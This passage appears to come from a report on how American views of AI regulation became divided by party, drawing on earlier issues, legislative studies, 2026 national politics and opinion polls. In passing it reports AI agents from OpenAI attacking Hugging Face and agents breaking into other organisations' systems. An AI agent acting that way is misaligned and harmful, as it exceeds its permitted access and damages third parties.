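The order of events supports a causal reading but does not prove it. Democrats talk about the climate most when a bill is before Congress, which also gives people new reasons to worry about energy prices. A Republican who grew more sceptical in 2009 may have been reacting to Democratic politicians or to the cost of the remedy during a recession, which would be solution aversion.

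### COVID-19

With COVID-19, the same sequence took only weeks. On 28 February 2020, President Trump described Democratic criticism of his response to the virus as "their new hoax". In late March, Shana Gadarian, Sara Wallace Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans. Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to say that they washed their hands more often and avoided gatherings. Party predicted people's behaviour, worries and policy preferences more consistently than anything else in the survey. The researchers followed the same people over the next year and reported in *Pandemic Politics* (2022) that the divisions lasted.

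Smartphone location data suggests that many of the differences in reported precautions were real, although some people might have exaggerated theirs to please an interviewer or their own side. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) adjusted for differences such as local case numbers and still found that people in Republican areas reduced their movements less than people in Democratic areas.

This is a problem for the argument that people follow their group only when a mistake won't harm them, since catching the virus could kill them. But many people may not have seen a choice between safety and loyalty. Someone who trusted Trump's assurances would have thought the risk was small and had no reason to stop seeing friends.

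COVID-19 vaccines fit the leaders-first sequence less neatly. Trump's administration paid for much of their development, and he later claimed credit for them. Yet Republicans became less willing than Democrats to get vaccinated, and when Trump recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed. By then his supporters had been hearing doubts about the vaccines for months from other Republican politicians and from commentators they trusted. A leader evidently has less influence on an issue once the opposite view has become common in his party.

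A preregistered experiment, *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), tested two explanations for why the partisan gap over vaccines grew substantially during the 2010s. Republicans and Democrats might process false claims differently, or hear different things from their leaders. American adults read about a new vaccine. Some also read misinformation about it, and some of those then read a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders.

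The misinformation made people in both parties think the vaccine was more harmful, with no significant difference in effect between them. The correction reduced perceived harm only when it came from the reader's own party, and this was about equally true of Democrats and Republicans. The preprint concludes that the gap between the parties probably reflects years of messages from party leaders more than any difference in how the two sides handle information.

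That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which has not yet been peer reviewed. The experiment shows that corrections from party leaders can change opinions of an unfamiliar vaccine, but it cannot show that leaders' messages caused the gap of the 2010s. The parties may also differ by an amount too small for the experiment to detect. Still, the similar results for the two parties are useful evidence against the idea that only one side depends on its own leaders.

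### The ozone layer

Damage to the ozone layer is closely comparable to climate change, because scientists warned of an invisible, global danger from industrial gases and the remedy was regulation. Ronald Reagan's administration negotiated the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals responsible, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0.

Some Republicans did object. Officials in Reagan's government argued over the ozone treaty, and in 1995 the House Republican Tom DeLay introduced a bill to repeal the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals. The bill failed, and voters were never expected to take their party's side on ozone.

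There are several plausible reasons. A conservative president had endorsed the treaty, so supporting it could not mark anyone as a Democrat. DuPont, the largest producer, had backed international limits since 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. The costs fell on a few manufacturers, and most people only had to buy a different refrigerator when their old one wore out. Nobody can tell from one case which of these reasons mattered most.

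A later vote suggests that the policy area matters too. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2022 the Senate approved an amendment limiting them under the same treaty. The earlier vote had been unanimous, but this one was 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor. Many manufacturers again supported the limits, but the treaty had become partly a climate measure.

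### Four triggers in the state legislatures

Jacobson and colleagues studied AI before it had clear party cues. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identified four factors that could divide the parties: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they choose, which stakeholders take part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of.

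Legislators in the survey agreed on general questions but were divided on some specific ones. Across both parties, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait.

| State legislators' answers | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
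| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators the researchers contacted took part, including about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With so few respondents, a gap between the parties is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds roughly 18 points. The gaps over regulation, policing and weapons are larger than that. The survey found a small gap over social risks, but the real gap could be larger. The legislators who answered may also have cared more about AI than those who didn't.

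The laws show what happened when legislators had to vote:

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to documents about tools that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI reviews video interviews for jobs | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race when AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Small bloc of Republicans against |
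| Colorado, 2021 | Testing and reporting by insurers that use AI in pricing | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause on new facial recognition tools for police and schools | Republicans divided |

In Idaho, supporters of a bill on assessment tools first argued that the tools could be racially biased, which opponents denied or called speculative. The bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then focused on transparency, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The legislature removed a requirement that the tools be free of bias, and the rest of the bill passed without opposition. The shift to transparency saved the bill but left defendants with a weaker law.

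The choice of policy tool mattered in Illinois. Legislators in both parties agreed to require employers to tell applicants about AI. Two years later, some Republicans thought that even requiring them to report statistics would burden small businesses too much. Jacobson and her co-authors suspect that the earlier agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans may have accepted a light rule to head off a stronger one, while Democrats may have seen it as a first step towards a stronger one. If so, the agreement could last only until someone proposed a stronger rule.

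Colorado's two laws drew different witnesses. Insurance associations opposed the 2021 bill, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics were present. A year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the limits on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed them. Legislators in both parties had said in the survey that they would listen to academics on AI's ethical effects, but Republicans gave companies' views much more weight than Democrats did.

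Industry sometimes pushes Republicans toward regulation. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft Idaho's law because the assessment tools threatened their business. An industry that expects to lose customers to AI might likewise persuade Republicans to support rules on it.

The last trigger is the policy area. Insurance pricing brought in an old dispute about discrimination and the market. Facial recognition might have divided legislators if the bill had been only about policing, but it also covered schools. Politicians can sometimes choose the policy area in which they present a new subject, which Jacobson et al. call subsystem shopping. For example, they could present a bill on AI agents that break into computers as business regulation or as national security.

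The comparisons cannot isolate any one trigger, because the Colorado bills differed in the problem, the witnesses and the policy area, and the second Illinois bill differed from the first in both the problem and the tool. The study also covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out any that partisan conflict defeated.

A party division that begins in any of these ways may rest on honest disagreement. But once a vote splits along party lines, people who have never read the bill could take a position based on how their party voted rather than on what the bill would do.

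### Local officials after ChatGPT

One large shift in opinion was towards agreement. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected local officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| Officials who thought government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
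| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap | 32 points | 16 points |

The share of all officials who expected AI's effects over the century to be negative also rose, from 35 to 55 per cent. A shared event seems to have moved people in both parties, with Republicans moving towards the position Democrats already held. If Republicans had mainly wanted to differ from Democrats, we would expect them to have moved away from that position. But Democrats had less room to rise, which explains some of the narrowing between the parties, and other events that year may have contributed.

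Hatz and colleagues also found that officials in the two parties expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about policy. This suggests that their views about government divided them more than their views about the technology. Yet 52 per cent of officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Such officials have good reason to look for guidance, and national leaders offered more of it from 2025.

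### National cues, 2025 to mid-2026

In 2024, House leaders set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 members backed its recommendations. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025. The next month, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

The first big fight over preemption did not follow party lines. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on most state AI rules into a budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The count overstates the agreement, since Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once the ban was clearly going to lose. Still, voters who took their cue from Republican senators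 that summer would have learned that the party was willing to let states regulate.

Trump's executive order of December 2025 gave the opposite cue. It created the task force to challenge state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That month, the Schneier on Security opinion essay *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argued that the order had clarified where each political faction stood and had put Trump on the side of economic elites against populists in his own movement.

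Some prominent Republicans did not follow him. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objected to federal preemption and proposed state protections against harm from AI. Senator Josh Hawley became one of the fiercest critics of the AI industry. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

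On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres, a few months after Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. The bill gave people on the left a clear cue about the AI industry, though a halt to construction is different from a rule on testing or audits.

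By June 2026 members of Congress were clearly divided by party over AI. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, collected public statements and bills from 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and a few independents. It classed nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans as positive towards AI and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats as critical. In each party, fewer than 15 per cent held the view most common in the other.

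Anusha Mathur, who built the database, calls her method subjective. It also combined views of AI with views on regulation, because members who sponsored safeguards usually counted as critical of AI and those who wanted deregulation as positive. She wrote to every member to check her ratings, and so many uneasy Democratic offices responded that she moved a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, to say that its member was very positive. Republicans seemed more comfortable with their party's label than Democrats did.

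The members of Congress gave reasons of both principle and party. Tom McClintock, a Republican, said that "the less government is involved in this, the better", a view many Republicans held long before Trump entered politics. Another Republican, Vince Fong, called the president's leadership "critical". Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society observed that technology companies had allied themselves so visibly with Trump that they made easy enemies for Democrats eager to oppose him. A Democrat who supports audits in order to oppose Trump has a detached stance.

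Other countries show a similar left–right division, which suggests that American leaders did not create all of it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed what politicians said about AI and work in about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. Mainstream and radical right parties mostly favoured adopting AI and investing in it. The left was divided, with social democrats leaning towards adoption while the radical left was the clearest source of demands for restriction.

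Chueri and Törnberg also found that, among parties of the same general outlook, those in government were more likely to present AI as an opportunity, while opposition parties leaned towards threats and regulation. Some of the Democrats' caution may therefore come from being out of the White House. Governing parties may learn things about AI's benefits that their opponents don't, and they may also want credit for growth. The speeches in the study concern jobs, so they are only indirect evidence of how parties view rules on dangerous models.

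### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of AI. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement.

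Two days later, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) reports that he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* says he used the word "hoax" for warnings that AI might take over the world or destroy humanity.

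The September posts were a much stronger cue than the order on state laws because they said that the danger itself was invented. The order concerned who should regulate AI, so a supporter could accept it and still believe that the danger was real.

Trump's allies gave reasons that voters could evaluate. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the call for regulation looked like regulatory capture and that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission. Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging for regulation and compared it to a Trojan horse, as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports.

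Trump was also quarreling with Amodei's company. His administration had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk and had temporarily banned one of them, and in his posts he mocked Amodei as pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Reactive devaluation may have influenced him. But he had opposed strict regulation and spoken of a race with China long before the essay, and those views are enough to explain his refusal.

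The calls had not come from the Democratic Party, and reactions to them did not split along party lines. Sanders called the executives' agreement "a start" and wanted to prohibit superintelligence. The Democratic senator Jacky Rosen praised AI's potential benefits and asked for a hearing on its dangers. That week, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attended the same Washington event on keeping AI in the service of humans. Cruz had earlier said AI needed "rules and guardrails", though he thought slowing it down was impossible.

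At the end of the month, Trump signed the voluntary accord on AI with six technology executives. The accord and his June order on voluntary reviews of frontier models suggest that he objects to compulsory limits but not to all precautions. A loyal supporter could take a different message from him depending on whether they had read about the hoax or the accord.

### Money and the midterms

AI companies and investors spent heavily on both sides of the regulation debate in the November elections. Leading the Future, a funding network backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others, wanted light federal rules and spent at least $54 million. Public First, with money from Amodei and other AI safety advocates, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter rules. Both groups supported Democrats and Republicans, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110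 Million Midterm Fight* describes.

The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but backlash within OpenAI led its president, Greg Brockman, to drop a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

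In November, Democrats won control of Congress. By the start of December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues.

Several journalists treated the midterm result as a verdict on the AI industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in key races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who side with AI companies, citing Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. Both had campaigned on unease about data centres.

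The industry's election spending looks like a failure or a success depending on which races one counts. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combined AI and cryptocurrency groups and found that they had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. Yet 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed won (85 per cent), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 per cent). But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its money.

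A national swing of this size would have beaten many industry-backed Republicans even if no voter had cared about AI. Darline Graham lost a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, after groups opposed to strict AI rules spent millions on her campaign. Finding out whether that support hurt her would require comparing Republicans who received such money with others in similar seats who did not. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but such answers cannot show how they would have voted if AI had not been an issue.

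AI can become a party issue in both ways at once, with voters moving first on some questions and leaders on others. Data centres are the clearest case of voters moving first. Progressives and Trump supporters opposed local projects together in several states before candidates took up the cause. Preemption looks more like a case of leaders moving first, since few people outside politics had a view on it before the White House and Congress began to fight over it.

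Politicians also act on what they believe an election meant. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". If Democrats conclude that attacking AI companies wins seats, they will do it more often, and voters will come to associate AI regulation with Democrats even if that conclusion is wrong.

### Divisions inside the parties

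Republicans disagree about who should regulate AI and how dangerous it is. Trump, Vance and Sacks resist compulsory limits, while Hawley, DeSantis and Doug Fiefia of Utah want rules. Fiefia's bill would require AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race to succeed DeSantis, but Donalds then supported state AI regulation. Republican voters can therefore find conservatives they admire on both sides.

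Democrats are divided mainly over how far to go. Sanders and Casar have a bill that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, has proposed a similar ban. Others stress innovation. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future supported, talks about preserving American competitiveness, and Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement for his state's AI law in May. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the industry's election money obviously affects members of Congress. Self-interest may therefore keep some Democrats from opposing the industry as strongly as party feeling would encourage them to.

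Democrats still need at least four Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, where the threshold is 60. To override a presidential veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, which is about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than they have.

Some cross-party work has continued since the election. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican. House leaders of both parties have also backed using the annual defence bill to limit AI chip exports. These limits concern national security and competition with China, areas where Republicans are more willing to restrict companies.

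The FRONTIER Act's bipartisan support is more fragile. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the first draft together in June, when a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Trahan's revision would protect stricter state laws and add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

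Obernolte could have good reasons to refuse, since a single national standard was much of what he wanted from the bill. But if the bill goes forward with only Democratic support, many people will first hear of compulsory audits as a Democratic proposal. Under the June draft, they would have first heard of the same idea with a Republican's name attached.

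## Do Americans' views on AI safety measures follow party?

By the summer of 2026, voters were much less divided over AI than their members of Congress were. In polls from 2025 and 2026, the gap between Democrats and Republicans ranges from 1 to 65 percentage points, and much of the variation comes from what the pollsters asked.

It also matters who ran each poll. The Pew Research Center and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center recruit people at random and do not campaign on AI. The Associated Press runs its polls with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the party figures from their September poll. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters who had volunteered for online panels. The survey's sponsor was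 the institute (AIPI), which TIME describes as a non-profit that advocates caution.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | AIPI, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
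| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Bar states from regulating AI | AIPI, June 2026 | 16% | 20% | 4 |
| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Donald Trump | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

### Concern and pace

Pew asked 5,023 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but Anderson and Bishop report that Republicans' concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. Democrats' concern rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2025, which made the two parties equally concerned.

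Between 2023 and 2025, Republicans grew less worried about AI and Democrats grew more worried. Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, so these changes fit the idea that people worry more about AI when the rival party holds the White House. But that idea doesn't fit the 15-point rise in worry among Democrats between 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a likelier cause of that rise.

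By 2026 Democrats may have become the more worried party. In AIPI's poll, 61 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. Neither question matches Pew's, so the comparison with 2025 is rough.

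The gap between the parties over whether AI is moving too fast seems to have grown quickly. YouGov found a 5-point gap at the start of June, and AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in its poll of 24 to 28 September. The share of Republicans who called the pace too fast was 12 points lower in the later poll, and the share of Democrats was 5 points higher. AP-NORC began its interviews ten days after Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, so Republicans may have taken their cue from him.

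That reading is uncertain, because the two polling firms worded the question differently and may have sorted independents into parties differently. News of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems also came out between the polls, and it probably made people in both parties more worried.

Republicans also have reasons of their own to accept a faster pace. According to the Los Angeles Times, they were more likely than Democrats to say in an AP-NORC poll that economic growth and competition with countries such as China were highly important. Someone with those priorities could think the pace is about right without having heard of Trump's posts. The same person could also want safeguards, since most people in both parties said that keeping AI under human control was highly important.

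### Particular safeguards

AIPI asked about 15 measures, and its report calls the differences between the parties negligible. On seven of them, the figures were:

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 84% | 83% |
| Mandatory standards, rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
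| Government-led standards, rather than company-led ones | 67% | 61% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 65% | 71% |
| Government national-security testing | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |

About 339 of the poll's respondents were Republicans. If there were about as many Democrats, the margin of error on a party gap is roughly 7 points for the off switch and 10 points for export controls, after allowing for AIPI's weighting. Of the gaps in the table, only the one on export controls is larger than its margin. These margins also assume a random sample, but the respondents came from a panel of volunteers.

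Republicans gave more support than Democrats to the measures that concern national security, and Democrats gave more to government-led standards. This pattern looks more like older differences between the parties over security and government than like party positions for or against AI safety. If the parties had such positions, the same party's supporters should have been more favorable to every measure. People may have learned their priorities on security and government from their party, but they are applying them to what each measure would do.

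Some of the agreement between the parties comes from how AIPI asked its questions. For the off switch, people had to agree or disagree with a statement. Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, which pushes both parties' figures up and closer together. On mandatory standards, the alternative was no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity, so a Republican who wanted a few light rules had to choose one of those two options or "not sure".

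Wording also changed the party gap on pre-release review. When AIPI asked whether people supported a formal review process, 64 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans did. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a USA Today story carried by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, reports 76 and 64 per cent for the same poll. Those figures probably come from another question, which offered a choice between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a lighter approach, because overall support is 68 per cent in both. The 12-point gap is wider than the 11-point gap on export controls, which AIPI calls the widest in the study. Nearly all the change was among Democrats, who may have liked the comparison with drug regulation or disliked the alternative.

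The Annenberg surveys show a much wider gap between the parties than AIPI's. In the spring, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. By the summer the figures were 80 and 58 per cent. The summer gap of 22 points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Few of the remaining Republicans wanted less regulation. Nine per cent said the government had done too much, about the same share as among Democrats, while 31 per cent said it had done about the right amount. The parties disagree mainly about whether present policy is adequate. In June 2026 that policy included Trump's voluntary reviews of frontier models, so a Republican might have called it adequate out of support for either the reviews or Trump.

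### State and federal rules

Preemption is a good test of whether Republican voters follow Trump closely on AI, because he had spent months trying to stop states from regulating it. Only 20 per cent of Republicans told AIPI that states should be barred from doing so, compared with 16 per cent of Democrats. The most popular answer in both parties, chosen by 54 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans, was that states should be free to act until Congress passes federal legislation.

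Voters who chose "until Congress acts" did not necessarily oppose Trump's policy. The White House had asked Congress for a national standard to replace state rules, and a voter who liked that plan could reasonably give that answer. AIPI's question separates people who want no state rules from people who want some, but it does not show how many would accept preemption in exchange for a federal law.

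Annenberg asked in the spring which level of government should take the lead. Democrats preferred the federal government to the states by 57 per cent to 15, and Republicans by 47 to 15. More than a third of Republicans were unsure, as were 28 per cent of Democrats. Some Republicans may have been torn, because their party has often defended the powers of the states and Trump wanted to limit those powers. Others had probably never considered the question.

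Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, using a question that named the parties. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025), 56 per cent of Democrats wanted their leaders in Congress to work to block the Republican policy, as did 62 per cent of independents. If dislike of Republicans had been the main motive, support should have been higher among Democrats than among independents. The difference may be due to chance, but the poll doesn't suggest that naming the parties made Democrats unusually eager.

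### Companies and politicians

Americans' opinions of some AI companies have divided by party faster than their opinions of safeguards. The Axios Harris Poll 100 rates the reputations of the most visible US companies. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X.

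Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, although it makes products similar to OpenAI's. People's views of AI as a technology can't easily explain why the two companies' gaps differ, but the companies' politics might. OpenAI had worked more comfortably with the Trump administration than Anthropic had. Anthropic had angered the administration by refusing to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

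If Democrats were choosing companies mainly to spite Trump, however, they would probably rate Anthropic far higher than Republicans do. Perhaps few people had followed the dispute, or perhaps Republicans who had grown warmer towards AI companies made an exception for Anthropic. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

People can like a company's brand without trusting it with safety. In the Demand Progress poll, 18 per cent of Republicans and 8 per cent of Democrats trusted technology companies to give safety enough priority, and 74 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats thought the companies had too much influence over AI policy.

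The widest gap was on whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump of regulating AI. In Annenberg's survey, 73 per cent of Democrats thought she would have, compared with 8 per cent of Republicans. The same survey found a gap of 24 points on whether the government had done too little. The questions differ in substance, but much of the extra 41 points probably came from people's general opinion of Harris and Trump.

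The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that AI had the smallest party gap of the eight subjects on which the survey compared Harris with Trump. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky calls this relative lack of polarisation striking. But the center's full results put the gap at 65 points on AI, compared with 66 on the cost of prescription drugs and 74 to 79 on the other six subjects. AI stands out more clearly in the share of people who thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, which was 24 per cent on AI and 7 per cent on immigration.

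How many people prefer their own party on AI also depends on the answers a poll offers. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 84 per cent of Republicans picked their own. When AP-NORC let people choose neither party or both, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats picked their own, and roughly three in ten of each chose neither.

### How much a stance reveals about party

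The formula for reading a stance as a sign of membership can use these figures. Suppose an observer thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican, and then hears her say that AI is developing too fast. On AP-NORC's figures, the chance that she is a Democrat becomes

76 ÷ (76 + 54) ≈ 58 per cent.

If she says instead that powerful AI systems should have an off switch, AIPI's figures give

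88 ÷ (88 + 83) ≈ 51 per cent,

which is almost no better than a coin toss. The same calculation for other answers, and for people who do not give them, produces these results:

| Answer | Chance she is a Democrat if she gives it | Chance if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | 90% | 23% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 58% | 32% |
| AI is developing too fast | 58% | 34% |
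| Powerful AI should have an off switch | 51% | 41% |
| AI needs export controls | 46% | 58% |

Wanting an off switch therefore doesn't signal a person's party, and thinking that AI is moving too fast signals it only weakly. A Republican can say either without giving friends much reason to doubt his loyalty, but saying that Harris would have regulated AI better would give them more reason.

Saying the pace is fine lowers the estimated chance that a person is a Democrat from 50 to 34 per cent, while saying it is too fast lowers the estimated chance that a person is a Republican only from 50 to 42 per cent. If people do hide their views on pace to fit in, Democrats have somewhat more reason to hide a relaxed view than Republicans have to hide a worried one.

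A complaint about the pace was an even weaker sign of party in YouGov's poll, where knowing that someone had made it raised the chance that they were a Democrat only to 52 per cent. If the change between the polls is real, the stance has become a better indicator of party, but it is still much weaker than an opinion of Harris.

This assumes that observers know the true figures, but few people read polls closely. Someone who believed that 90 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast would put the chance that a person with this view is a Democrat at 75 per cent. Friends who overestimate the gap between the parties could therefore treat a stance as a sign of party when it hardly is one. The calculation also doesn't explain why anyone holds the stance. People might adopt a weakly partisan opinion purely out of loyalty, or reach a strongly partisan one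 by careful study.

### Trust in the people who regulate

Distrust of government does not seem to explain the party gaps on AI regulation, although Republicans are often said to oppose AI rules because they doubt that officials can write good ones. Pew's March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults found that 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. If distrust made people oppose regulation, Democrats should have wanted less of it than Republicans did.

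The two answers make more sense if respondents were judging the Trump administration. A Democrat who expects Trump's officials to regulate badly can also think they have regulated too little. Pew's question about the European Union supports this reading, since 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with a third of Republicans, which suggests that Democrats' distrust did not extend to all regulators.

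In two polls, majorities of both parties favoured government regulation of AI over self-regulation by companies. AIPI found that 67 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. In October 2026, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) and the University of Georgia asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia whether the government should be doing more to regulate AI, as opposed to companies regulating themselves. Republican support was again 61 per cent, but Democratic support was 82 per cent. Democrats may have been more supportive in this poll because the phrase "doing more" prompted them to judge what the present government has done.

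Other differences could have produced the same result. The Georgia poll covered one state, used telephone interviews and came after Trump's posts in September. Repeating the question under a Democratic president would provide more convincing evidence. If Democrats then became more satisfied and Republicans less so while the rules stayed the same, most of the gap would have come from opinions about who was in office. That would not prove party loyalty, because voters can have good reasons to trust one set of officials more than another.

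### Work, education and attention

In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of workers to examine how much differences in jobs and education explain the partisan gap in AI use. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans reported using AI frequently at work. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for education. Among people in the same occupations and industries, it reversed.

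An apparently political difference in behaviour was therefore mostly a difference in schooling and work. Opinions about regulation are harder to explain this way. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63 per cent of heavy users and 71 per cent of non-users said the government had done too little. If using AI caused that difference of 8 points, a 5-point gap in use between the parties would change the gap in opinion by only

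0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points.

It would also change it in the wrong direction, making Democrats slightly less keen on regulation.

Education could still matter in other ways. For example, graduates might be more comfortable with regulation whether or not they use AI. To find out, a researcher would have to compare opinions on audits or testing between Democrats and Republicans with the same education and similar jobs. Bloom and Makridis made that comparison for AI use.

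Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats' and Republicans' estimates of the risk of losing a job to AI were statistically indistinguishable through 2025 but 4.2 points apart by the first quarter of 2026. Work and education did not explain this difference. At about the same time, Annenberg asked a broader question about lost jobs or reduced hours and found a much wider gap. Among people with jobs, 50 per cent of Democrats and 32 per cent of Republicans were worried.

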